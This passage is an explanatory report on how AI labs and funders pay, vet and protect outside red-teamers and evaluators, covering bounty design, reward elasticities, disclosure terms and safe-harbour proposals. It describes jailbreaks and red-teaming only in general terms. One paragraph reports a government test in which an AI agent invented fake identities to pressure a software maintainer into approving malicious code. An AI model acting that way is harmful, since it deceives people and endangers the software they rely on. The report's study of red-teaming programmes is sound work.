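# Paying and verifying distributed contributors to AI safety evaluations and red-teaming

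## What is being bought, and why its quality is hard to see

AI laboratories, government institutes and charitable funders pay people outside their own staff to help test AI systems for safety. The work includes attacking a model's protections, writing test tasks and exam questions, rating model output, measuring how well people do the same tasks, and maintaining testing software. The buyer is the organisation that commissions and pays for the work, and contributors are the people who do it, usually remotely and often part-time. A buyer can easily count what contributors send in, but telling good work from bad is harder. Much of the design of these programmes, from the form of payment to the detailed terms, is meant to address this difficulty.

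### Terms

Suppose a public library puts a chatbot on its website and wants it never to swear. An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The library might send the chatbot 500 ordinary questions and count the replies that contain a swear word. A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from giving output it should not give. The library's safeguard is a filter that holds back any reply containing a listed word. More serious safeguards stop a model from giving dangerous help. In *red-teaming*, people try to make the system fail so that someone can fix the fault. The library might ask two members to spend an afternoon provoking the chatbot. An input that gets a swear word past the filter is a *jailbreak*.

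The library could pay for jailbreaks through a *bounty*, a payment promised in advance for any result that meets stated conditions, such as $20 for each new jailbreak. Or it could hold a *prize competition* and divide a fixed $500 among the five people who find the most. Either way, someone has to do the *triage*, the first sorting of reports into valid (a working jailbreak), invalid (a doctored screenshot), duplicate (a second copy of yesterday's jailbreak) and out of scope (a complaint about opening hours).

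Real sums are larger. OpenAI's bounty for security faults now pays up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Gray Swan's relaunched red-teaming contest offers $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

Usage of the terms "evaluation" and "red-teaming" varies somewhat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations broadly enough to cover a system's vulnerability and potential impact, which would make red-teaming one kind of evaluation. The two also inform each other. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used prompts that red-teamers had written to test its image generator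 DALL-E 3 as seeds for automated evaluations, which staff could then repeat cheaply.

### From software bugs to model behaviour

Bug bounties for software came before those for AI. In 2019 Google alone paid $6.5 million to people who reported faults, according to Engadget. Early AI bounties targeted bias; *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, cites Twitter's 2021 bounty on its image-cropping algorithm. In April 2023 OpenAI launched a bounty that paid $200 to $20,000 for reports of security holes but excluded model safety issues (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI explained in the rules, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. It asked people to report them through a separate form. Laboratories later opened bounties for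 these issues too, but in mid-2025 a Future of Life Institute comparison of seven developers listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a whole set of blocked requests.

OpenAI's reason matters because it concerns what the buyer gets for the money. An engineer who fixes a login flaw can repeat the steps in the report and confirm that they no longer work. The 2023 bounty worked for flaws of this kind, and OpenAI had rewarded 409 of them by March 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported. But a jailbreak tends to have close variants, and blocking one wording may leave the others working. For much the same reason, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studied safety bounties in the first half of 2023, expected them to do less for AI than bug bounties do for cybersecurity.

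It still considered them worth trying. A laboratory that sorts many submissions by type can see which kinds of attack are easy, even if no single submission teaches it anything. On that view, the buyer is paying for a body of evidence about a model, and fixing the model is only one use for it.

### Five kinds of work

Evidence of this sort comes in several forms, and they differ most in what it costs to check them.

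A demonstrated failure is a jailbreak or other fault together with proof that it happens. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI asks its outside testers for the exact prompt and output, the category of the finding, a risk level on a set scale and some explanation of how they chose that level. The buyer can rerun the prompt for very little money, but models do not always answer the same way twice, so a single rerun is weak evidence. For attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, OpenAI (2026) requires the behaviour to recur at least half the time. A short trial can misjudge borderline cases, because a fault that truly recurs on half of all attempts will appear fewer than five times in ten about 38% of the time.

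Deciding whether the output matters is the expensive part. Anyone can see that the library's chatbot swore, but it takes a chemist to judge whether a page of chemistry would help someone do harm. Ahmad and colleagues expect such judgements to require more knowledge as models improve.

A test task consists of a piece of work for an AI agent, such as repairing a fault in a small program, and a way of scoring the result. An exam question comes with an answer key. At first, the two look equally easy to check. A good task or question has instructions that a competent stranger can follow, scoring that accepts every right solution and no wrong one, and a difficulty close to what the writer stated. It should also be new to the model, because a model that has trained on it will score too high, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call data contamination.

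A cheap way to check an item is to give it to current models and see whether they fail, as Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, did. But a model's answer can differ from the key either because the question is very hard or because the question is easy and the key is wrong. To tell which, someone with the writer's expertise has to work through the item without seeing the solution, so checking a task that takes a day costs a day of an expert's pay.

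Ratings are judgements of a model's output, such as which of two replies is safer. Developers use them to score evaluations and to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns from people's preferences. Careless ratings can therefore affect a model's behaviour. A good rating comes from someone who read both replies and applied the buyer's instructions, but the rating itself doesn't show whether they did. Someone who picks at random will match a careful rater half the time. So the buyer has to judge the rater over many items, either by including some whose answers it already knows or by comparing several people's answers. Neither method works well where careful people disagree.

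A human baseline measures how well or how fast people do a task, for comparison with AI. A related method, the uplift study, compares people who have an AI model with people who have, say, only the internet. A good baseline needs contributors with the right background who tried properly, recorded their time honestly and used no forbidden help. The last condition is hard to check remotely because chatbots are so easy to use. The buyer may receive only a result and a time, such as "solved, 3 hours 40 minutes". The same person can't repeat the task because they already know the solution. A new person costs about as much as the first and will probably take a different time even if the first time was accurate, so one repetition can't confirm or refute the figure.

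Buyers also pay for maintenance, which keeps shared software or a test suite working after its release. Good maintenance leaves little to see. The tests run on this month's models, the answer keys that users complained about have been corrected, and scores from spring remain comparable with scores from autumn. A buyer can check in minutes whether a suite runs, but can't see the breakages that a maintainer prevented, and neglect may take months to show.

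### Why buyers go outside, and what they give up

A laboratory could avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the work in-house, where a manager knows who is working on what. One reason to use outside contributors is their range of skills. Ahmad and colleagues mention knowledge of regional politics, law and medicine, and describe scientists who tested OpenAI's o1 models on biological experiment protocols and laboratory safety. Another reason is that more people can take part. When Anthropic tested a prototype safeguard, 183 people attacked it over two months. Rethink Priorities estimated that ordinary bug bounties attract roughly one participant per $50 of prize money, but this measures turnout and is little guide to how many useful findings a bounty will produce.

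Buyers also want independence. Outside testers reduce real or apparent conflicts of interest, and Adam Gleave, head of the research organisation FAR AI, told Rethink Priorities that avoiding bad incentives was among the largest advantages of bounties over other kinds of stress-testing. But the independence is partial, because the buyer still writes the rules, decides which reports earn money and often controls publication. OpenAI's 2023 bounty forbade researchers to disclose their submissions. Katie Moussouris, founder of the firm Luta Security, told TechTarget that this was shortsighted, that the best researchers refuse such terms when pay is not guaranteed, and that the public should hear about faults a company chooses not to fix. OpenAI (2026) still requires participants in its private bounty on biological risks to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

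Buyers have a reason for such terms, because using outside testers means giving up some secrecy. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse if it leaks, and that testers with early access to a model may gain an edge in their own research or business. Moussouris's objection is stronger for faults that a company has decided not to fix than for a jailbreak that its engineers are still working to block.

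The buyer also loses control over quality. OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. According to Rethink Priorities, one researcher felt that none of the entries gave OpenAI a valuable new insight, although they added examples of known problems. That researcher mainly blamed mistakes in setting up the contest, and would in future ask each entrant for a portfolio of examples of one specific issue. Since then, AI has made plausible-looking reports much easier to write. In July 2026, the software-hosting company GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of such reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

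Buyers also lose knowledge of how much effort contributors put in, and this loss is the easiest to overlook. Anthropic's figure for the time 183 people spent attacking its prototype, more than 3,000 hours, is an estimate.

### Hidden effort and paid measures

How much to trust a safeguard that survives red-teaming depends on how hard people tried to break it, but the buyer sees only the result. Economists treat this as a case of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016) gives the example of fully insured drivers who become more careless. In red-teaming, a contributor's report of forty hours of attacks and no jailbreak is equally consistent with a strong safeguard and with a contributor who did not do the work.

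Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the safeguard has a hole, and that a tester who really works the forty hours would find such a hole 60% of the time. If that tester reports finding nothing, the chance of a hole falls to about 29%. If the buyer suspects that half of its testers never try, the same report lowers the chance only to about 41%, so the buyer gets less than half the reduction in uncertainty for the same fee.

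Paying for something visible, such as the number of jailbreaks, creates another problem, because people optimise whatever measure earns them money. If a buyer offers $100 per jailbreak, a contributor who has found one may submit it in ten slightly different wordings instead of looking for others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the general theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which covers jobs that have several tasks, or one task with several dimensions. Their example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers have limited time, and a bonus for scores encourages them to spend more of it on test practice and less on anything the test leaves out.

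When an important part of the work cannot be measured, a stronger reward for the measurable part can leave the buyer worse off than a weaker one, even if contributors are honest. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described how his research moved from narrow models of performance pay to a broader view in which firms also rely heavily on nonfinancial ways of directing people's effort.

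How serious each problem is depends on the type of work. Buyers can easily rerun a demonstrated failure, so they can pay by result without knowing much about effort, but it is harder to decide what counts as one result. For ratings and human baselines, buyers mostly want effort, which is also what they can observe least. Test questions have both problems, because a writer whose pay depends on models failing can earn it with a hard question or a wrong answer key. For maintenance, there is hardly any measure on which to base pay.

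## Choosing the form and size of payment

People who attack AI systems spend much of their time finding nothing. The form of payment determines whether the buyer or the contributor bears the cost of that time, and the size of the payment determines which contributors are willing to bear it.

### Five forms of payment

| Form | Who bears the risk of finding nothing | Effort it draws out | Work it suits |
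|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per valid result (a bounty) | Contributor | Searching for whatever the rules count as a result | Failures that the buyer can rerun |
| Prizes by rank | Contributor, who also risks losing to rivals | Finding more than others before a deadline | Quick, broad exploration of a new model |
| Hourly contract | Buyer | Time, though not necessarily care | Ratings, human baselines, long attacks on strong safeguards |
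| Staged payments | Both, one instalment at a time | Finishing each stage to an agreed standard | Test tasks and sets of exam questions |
| Retainer | Buyer | Regular attention to one system | Maintenance, repeated tests of successive versions |

Research on bug bounties mostly compares amounts of money, so the case for one form of payment over another rests largely on reasoning about incentives. A bounty protects the buyer's budget, because the buyer pays little more than administrative costs in a month when nobody finds anything. But the buyer also learns little from such a month, since perhaps nobody was looking. An hourly contract costs the same whether or not the contributor finds anything, but the buyer can at least ask for a log of what the contributor tried.

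A prize competition fixes the total cost in advance, and the buyer pays it even if the best entries are poor. The average return for entrants can be tiny, as in OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest, where it was $6.67 in credits per entry. Ranking also gives little incentive to people who think they have little chance of winning, although one of them may have the unusual finding that the buyer needs.

Staged payments help most when the buyer can spot a bad idea early. Suppose a test task takes 40 hours to build, contributors want $100 an hour, and the buyer will reject half of all tasks. If the buyer pays only for accepted, finished tasks, contributors work 80 hours for each one, so the price has to be $8,000. If the buyer instead pays $400 for an outline, which takes the first four hours, and rejects the weak half of the outlines, each accepted task takes 44 hours of work and costs $4,400. The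 buyer saves less if faults show up only in the finished task.

A retainer pays someone to stay involved over a long period, and buyers can combine it with payment by result. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) describes how Google paid established security researchers a high retainer for regular participation, plus performance bonuses. Jack Cable, a leading researcher on the bounty platform HackerOne, found this model attractive. The retainer gives researchers an income even in months when they find little, while the bonus still gives them some reward for what they find.

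### What a bounty is worth per hour

A contributor can estimate the hourly value of a bounty by multiplying the bounty by the chance of winning it and dividing by the hours of work. Forty hours of work for a 1% chance at $25,000 has an expected value of $250, or $6.25 an hour. To match a contract that pays $100 an hour, the expected value would have to be $4,000, which requires a 16% chance of winning $25,000 or an 8% chance of winning $50,000.

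A specialist with a method that worked on a similar model may have a 16% chance of earning a bounty, while a newcomer has 1%, so the same bounty offers the specialist a professional rate and the newcomer very little. Newcomers who take part anyway tend to have spare time, few better-paid options or reasons other than money. Sridhar and Ng report that the vast majority of researchers on HackerOne work part-time and 27% are full-time students.

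Pay that is good on average can still be very risky. A specialist who makes five 40-hour attempts, each with a 16% chance of payment, has a 42% chance of earning nothing from 200 hours of work. Someone who depends on the income may prefer a contract at a lower rate.

Rivals reduce the value further when only the first report earns money. Suppose ten people each have an independent 16% chance of finding the same flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 83%, but each person's chance of being first is about 8%, so expected pay falls from $100 to about $52 an hour.

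Unpaid steps lower a contributor's effective hourly rate. If the rules add ten unpaid hours of paperwork and proof to the specialist's forty, $100 an hour becomes $80. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models what happens when a platform adds requirements, such as deposits or compulsory demonstrations, to keep out worthless reports. In its main numerical example, the number of expert researchers fell from about 26 to 9 while the bounty stayed the same. In a version where the company chose its best bounty before and after the change, it raised the bounty by 13% and still kept only 42% of its experts. These numbers are illustrative, because Oyama and colleagues chose the model's parameters instead of estimating them from data. The model also leaves out the worthless reports that such rules are meant to stop. Still, it shows that average earnings per researcher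 can be a misleading measure of success. They rose as the pool shrank, because each remaining expert won more often, even though the total amount of searching fell.

A stronger safeguard lowers everyone's chance of earning the bounty. If improvements cut the specialist's chance from 16% to 2%, the $25,000 bounty is worth $12.50 an hour, and the buyer would have to offer $200,000 to restore the rate of $100 an hour. If the buyer keeps the bounty at $25,000, people have less reason to look for flaws as the safeguard improves, and an absence of reports becomes weaker evidence that the safeguard works.

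Paying $4,000 for forty hours of work would cost the buyer the same on average as the $200,000 bounty. On a hardened target it may also draw more effort, because nobody knows the true chance of a find and contributors may assume that it is close to zero. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier experiment that supports this concern. On the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, higher rewards were effective if workers believed that the task responded to effort. A buyer can also combine the two forms. At a 2% chance of a find, a fee of $3,500 plus the original $25,000 bounty averages $100 an hour and still rewards a find.

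### How the supply of reports responds to price

The price elasticity of supply is the percentage change in quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 100% rise in rewards increases the number of reports by about 20%.

Sridhar and Ng estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to the average bounty was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme on HackerOne. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations from the platform's own records, covering August 2014 to January 2020, and controlled for the programme's age, the company's revenue and several other features. The median programme received four valid reports a month, so doubling its bounty would add less than one report a month.

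Sridhar and Ng concluded that money is not the main motive for most researchers, but their estimate is also consistent with researchers wanting the money and being unable to find many more flaws. The estimate is also weak evidence about cause. Sridhar and Ng used statistical instruments, meaning outside or earlier events that help to separate cause from effect, for the number of new programmes and the time companies took to fix flaws, but not for the bounty itself. If companies raise bounties when reports decline, the estimate will understate the effect of money. Sridhar and Ng also had no measure of how serious each flaw was, and they think this probably made their figure too low.

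Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it raised the rewards in its main bounty programme for the first time in about a decade. The maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive domains, the top tier, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July. Their data covered 957 distinct vulnerabilities reported by 487 people and excluded those found through special grants and live events.

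| Kind of flaw or report | Reports per month, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 to 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptional report quality | 1.5 to 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier | about 0.3 to 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The overall elasticity is close to the one from HackerOne, but the response at the top reward level was much stronger. The estimate for that level has a wide interval because it rests on very few reports, roughly six before the rise and twenty after. Still, a buyer who wants rare and serious finds has more reason to raise the top reward than the overall elasticity suggests.

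Some evidence suggests that the higher rewards caused the change. In two other Google programmes whose rates stayed the same, Wang and colleagues found no significant change in any kind of report. They also tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found one for top-tier flaws (p = 0.028), but not for reports overall (p = 0.27). Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products that October, which might also have drawn attention. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in top-tier and exceptional reports remained.

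Wang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as a change in the number of undiscovered flaws. Their measure of price also weakens the elasticities. They used the average amount Google paid per flaw, which depends on what people find as well as on the posted rates. This average rose by 76% even in the two programmes with unchanged rates.

### Who finds the flaws, and how finds fall off

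Google's extra reports came from a small group of unusually productive newcomers and from existing participants, who found more top-tier flaws. About as many newcomers joined each month as before. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to higher rewards, while people who stumble on a flaw during ordinary use mostly do not. Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those programmes lost part of what Google gained.

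In bug bounties generally, a small minority of researchers finds a large share of the flaws. According to a figure cited by Sridhar and Ng, the top 7% of researchers account for nearly 40% of valid submissions. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in public data from 35 HackerOne programmes. Among a programme's more productive researchers, those with ten times as many finds were about 43 times rarer. Earnings may be even more concentrated, because the largest rewards go to flaws that few people can find. Wang and colleagues report that the vast majority of newcomers to Google's programme never find a flaw that Google accepts.

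Finds also tend to come early. OpenAI's first bounty turned up 14 flaws within 24 hours of its launch in April 2023 (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*). In the HackerOne data, Maillart and colleagues found that the rate of finds peaked initially, then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On this curve, a programme ten times as old receives finds at about 40% of the earlier rate. But Twitter's rate stayed almost constant, and that of the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

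Rewards rose for later finds, but not by enough to keep people searching in the same programme. Maillart and colleagues calculated the expected payoff to one researcher from reaching the kth find in one programme. The total reward grew in proportion to k^1.40, while the probability of getting that far fell in proportion to k^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives k^−0.45, so the expected payoff at the tenth find is about 35% of its value at the first. For a researcher who works across many programmes, the same calculation gives k^0.19, a slight rise, so it makes sense to move to another programme when the current one gets harder, even before counting the researcher's time.

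Sridhar and Ng also found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th. In their main analysis, this effect was statistically clear only when they compared each programme with itself over time. Neither study shows whether researchers ran out of flaws or lost interest. The difference matters to a buyer because paying more might revive interest but wouldn't help if there were no flaws left to find.

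Evidence is mixed on whether new programmes draw people away from old ones. Maillart and colleagues found that each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect, although a Stanford thesis with the same title as their paper, *Hacking for Good*, did find a reduction. Sridhar and Ng object that companies may join the platform because existing programmes are receiving many reports, but that would tend to hide a negative effect, so it can't explain why Maillart and colleagues found one.

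Maillart and colleagues advise buyers to keep recruiting new people rather than trying to retain those who have done well, because each person's skills uncover only a limited number of flaws in one piece of software. However, Google's existing researchers found more top-tier flaws after it raised pay, which is a reason not to take this advice too far. The advice fits best where the target stays the same. A major update gives experienced people something new to examine, and Maillart and colleagues suggest temporarily raising rewards at such times.

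### OpenAI's security bounty in November 2026

OpenAI's bounty for security flaws now combines several of these methods. In March 2025 the company raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 and added bonuses for limited periods (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). The November 2026 changes kept $100,000 as the highest base bounty and raised the amounts below it. Pogorelec reported that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and that critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000, or more if they are exceptional.

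For most contributors, the new ranges matter more than the maximum because few will ever find an exceptional flaw. The higher rewards may moderately increase the number of reports. If Google's elasticity of 0.24 for high and critical flaws applied to OpenAI, quadrupling the rewards would bring roughly 70% more reports of such flaws. This estimate is rough at best because Google's figure comes from a smaller increase at a different company.

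The other parts of the scheme reward different things:

- A multiplier on the base bounty rewards high-quality reports. OpenAI's engineers can develop a fix more easily when a reliable demonstration isolates the flaw and shows when an attacker could exploit it. The multiplier pays contributors for the extra hours this takes after they have found something.
- A loyalty programme with five tiers gives larger bonuses at higher tiers, which rewards people for staying. It has some of the purpose of a retainer, but a loyal contributor who finds nothing still earns nothing.
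- Short campaigns have their own bonus pools for people who test newly launched features. They reward attention to new code, where nobody has yet picked out the easy flaws, and may recreate some of the burst of finds that follows a launch.
- Back-payment protects people who reported before the change. OpenAI applies the new ranges to reports still awaiting a bounty, and pays the difference on bounties it awarded in the previous 30 days. This can't draw out effort that people have already made, but it rewards prompt reporting. Without it, researchers who expected another rise would have a reason to hold their reports back.

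The scheme pays for security flaws in OpenAI's software, such as a hole that exposes another user's data, but not for getting a harmful answer out of ChatGPT. OpenAI runs a separate safety bounty, which Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, said pays up to $7,500 for problems such as an AI agent that carries out a harmful action at scale. Jailbreaks have their own bounties, so the November amounts are a poor guide to what the company pays for them.

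OpenAI also does not rely on bounties alone for security. By March 2025 its grant programme had reviewed over a thousand applications in two years, funded 28 research projects, and begun to offer small grants of model credits for trying out ideas. Grants suit work that needs support before there is any result to reward. The company had also brought in the firm SpecterOps to attack its systems continuously. In November 2026 OpenAI announced further testing by its own staff and researchers from another firm, Cathedral. A buyer that works directly with specialists can choose which systems they examine, whereas bounty hunters choose the systems where they expect to earn most.

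### Does money displace other motives?

Some people test AI systems out of curiosity, to build a reputation or because they worry about the harm such systems could do. One argument against paying them is that money changes how they see the work. A volunteer who would gladly give up a weekend as a public service may see it as badly paid work once the buyer offers $50. On this view, small payments do the most harm, since they weaken the original motive without providing a decent wage.

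Motives other than money also matter in bug bounties. Sridhar and Ng note that participation rises dramatically when companies on HackerOne start publishing the flaws that people find, which suggests that researchers value the publicity. Uber designed its 2016 programme partly to hire security staff, and Maillart and colleagues warn of a form of displacement in which people who don't expect a job offer may take part less. They did not measure this, and people can have other motives without money weakening them. A good test would compare similar programmes with no payment, a small payment and a large one.

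Google's July 2024 reward increase, however, provides some evidence that higher pay does not put off people who report flaws for other reasons. Wang and colleagues found that the number of newcomers did not fall, and that reports of lowest-tier flaws, whose rewards did not change, did not become a smaller share of the total. But Google was already paying for reports before the increase, so payment could have put these people off years earlier.

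Cutting pay has risks too. Oyama and colleagues cite the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, as acknowledging that even a lower reward would make the work less attractive to some highly skilled researchers. Unpaid work also excludes people who cannot afford to do it. A buyer who wants both groups can pay a proper rate, offer public credit and let volunteers decline the money.

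## Vetting contributors and protecting them

After setting the pay, a buyer has to decide whom to admit. Strict vetting keeps out careless and dangerous people, but it also turns away some who would have done good work. Admitted contributors take risks too, because they often start work before they know whether the buyer will pay, and because attacking a model usually breaks the terms of service that ordinary users accept.

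### Ways of admitting people

Under open entry, anyone may send in a report. Google runs its bounty for AI products this way, though it excludes people and places under sanctions. The buyer then has to do most of the screening in triage, which becomes expensive when an expert must review every report. Open entry wrongly excludes few people, mainly those who can't afford to work for an uncertain reward.

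Programs can use application forms to select contributors by background. OpenAI asks applicants to its private biology bounty for their name, affiliation and experience. In 2024, Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* sought experienced AI security researchers and people who had already shown skill at finding jailbreaks. Such questions deter casual entrants, but asking about affiliation can count against self-taught people who work alone.

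A buyer that recruits by invitation approaches people it already knows or trusts. This limits numbers, which Anthropic said it wanted in 2025 so that it could give participants timely feedback (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Capable people whom the buyer has never heard of lose out. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its access programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing, perhaps because companies had assigned few staff to a long queue. Companies could address the lack of replies by publishing a decision date and giving a short reason for each rejection, but this would not prevent favouritism.

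Contributors who are admitted may also get little work. OpenAI chooses which members of its red-team network to use for each project, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

An identity check ties an account to a real person, which helps a buyer enforce bans and sanctions and makes it harder for one person to enter a contest under several names. But it also excludes people without the right documents and people who use a pseudonym because an employer or government would object to their work. A buyer can exclude fewer people by letting a bounty platform hold the documents and by crediting contributors under any name they choose.

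In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent invented several online identities and used them to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). A plausible profile and fluent messages are therefore weak evidence that an applicant is a real person. A buyer who needs to be sure should ask for something harder to fake, such as a live interview combined with a document check.

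A trial task tests skill directly. Suppose 100 people apply and 20 of them are skilled. If the trial passes 80% of the skilled applicants and 10% of the others, the buyer admits 16 skilled people and 8 others. If the buyer instead requires a relevant degree or job, which half of the skilled applicants and 10% of the others have, the buyer admits 10 skilled people and 8 others. The requirement therefore excludes 10 skilled applicants, while the trial excludes 4.

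But if a trial lasts six hours and is unpaid, the 100 applicants spend 600 hours competing for 24 places, and people with jobs or children are the most likely to drop out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, avoids much of this problem by using paid work as the trial. It offers a bounty for test tasks and may fast-track people through its hiring process if it likes their submissions.

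Promoting contributors on their record works in a similar way. When Anthropic's spring 2025 bounty ended, its participants moved on to the next one. A record is hard to fake and takes no extra time from the contributor, but newcomers don't have one. It can also mislead when finds are rare, because even specialists often fail several times in a row. A buyer who promotes only people with finds would reject many specialists for bad luck. Clear reports and careful logs of failed attempts are fairer grounds for promotion.

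These methods also work in sequence. A buyer can leave harmless tasks open to everyone, promote people who do them well, and check identity only before giving access to dangerous material.

### Dangerous subjects and secrecy

Buyers are most selective when a successful attack could help someone do harm. A tester who gets past a biology safeguard has a method that works until the company fixes the fault, and may also have dangerous output. Even if each tester has only a 1% chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 testers and 87% with 200. Vetting aims to lower the risk from each tester, and keeping the group small limits how many people could leak. A nondisclosure agreement adds a legal penalty, but it mostly deters people who can be identified and have something to lose.

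Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must, with some exceptions, have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. These evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine companies' bounties, using evidence up to early June 2026. It found no public bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Disclosure rules varied widely among the other five.

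| Company and subject | Who may take part | What contributors may make public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | People it admits to a private programme | That the programme exists and that they take part |
| OpenAI, biology | People it invites or accepts | No prompts, outputs, findings or communications |
| Google, AI products | Anyone not under sanctions | Findings, at a time they choose, with advance notice |
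| Meta, privacy and security of its AI | Anyone | Findings, after a reasonable time for investigation |
| xAI, software security | Researchers on HackerOne | Findings, once xAI has closed the report |

The programmes differ in strictness partly because they cover different subjects. The two strictest pay for universal jailbreaks, while Meta and xAI pay for more traditional faults. A company can also have different rules for different work. OpenAI, for example, has a public safety bounty but keeps biological risks for private campaigns.

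The first argument against secrecy is that the company buying the tests has a conflict of interest. It controls publication and, if it picks its own testers, can favour people who share its views. Longpre and colleagues argue that such programmes can't replace independent research, and that regulators and the public need evidence from people the company did not select. Secrecy also hides from outsiders how much effort went into the testing.

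A nondisclosure agreement binds only the people who sign it. Once a company has released a model, anyone with an account can look for the same jailbreak and post it online. Secrecy therefore protects an unreleased model better than a released one. After release, it mainly gives the company time to fix the problem.

The two sides conflict less over results than over methods. Security is a good reason to withhold the prompts and outputs, at least until the company has fixed the fault, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of testers, their hours, the number of successful attacks and the time each repair took. Anthropic published the number of people who attacked its prototype safeguard and an estimate of their hours, which shows that a company can release such figures without revealing a method.

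### Safe harbour for good-faith testers

People who test a model without an invitation risk having the company close their accounts or, in principle, sue them. A legal *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer one, together with a "technical" safe harbour that protects testers' accounts.

The legal promise would protect testers from company lawsuits under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue over unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them to sue people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. Under the proposal, a company would treat good-faith testing as authorised under the first law and make no claim under the second. It would also waive any terms of use that forbid the testing,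 and if someone else sued the tester, it would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith. In return, testers would stay within scope, leave other people's data alone, report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Without warning or justification, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system copied existing images. The evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and informal discussions, so it shows that bans occur but not how often. It also leaves out people whom the risk of a ban deterred from doing such research.

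One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on how people behaved, which a court or reviewer could judge afterwards, and that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This reply is convincing for bias or copyright research, where a wrong decision does limited damage, but less so for biology, where a dangerous answer can't be taken back once a model has given it.

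Their other suggestion, which fits such cases better, is for universities or nonprofit organisations to approve researchers in advance, give them access through traceable accounts and answer for any misuse. Independent approval would also reduce favouritism, unless the company recognised only a few friendly institutions. A company unwilling to share decisions about access could instead offer a transparent way to appeal bans.

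Even a generous promise from a company can't bind prosecutors, and producing some kinds of image is illegal whatever the purpose. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Research into whether a chatbot gives biased advice, for example, may not involve a security flaw in the usual sense.

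Longpre and a larger group followed the 2024 proposal with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), on reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. It proposes legal protection, standard report forms and a shared system for passing reports to everyone a flaw affects. Sharing matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and a strict nondisclosure agreement can stop the finder from warning the second company. Anthropic's public security bounty avoids this problem by letting researchers report similar flaws to other organisations (Anthropic).

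### Who has adopted safe-harbour terms

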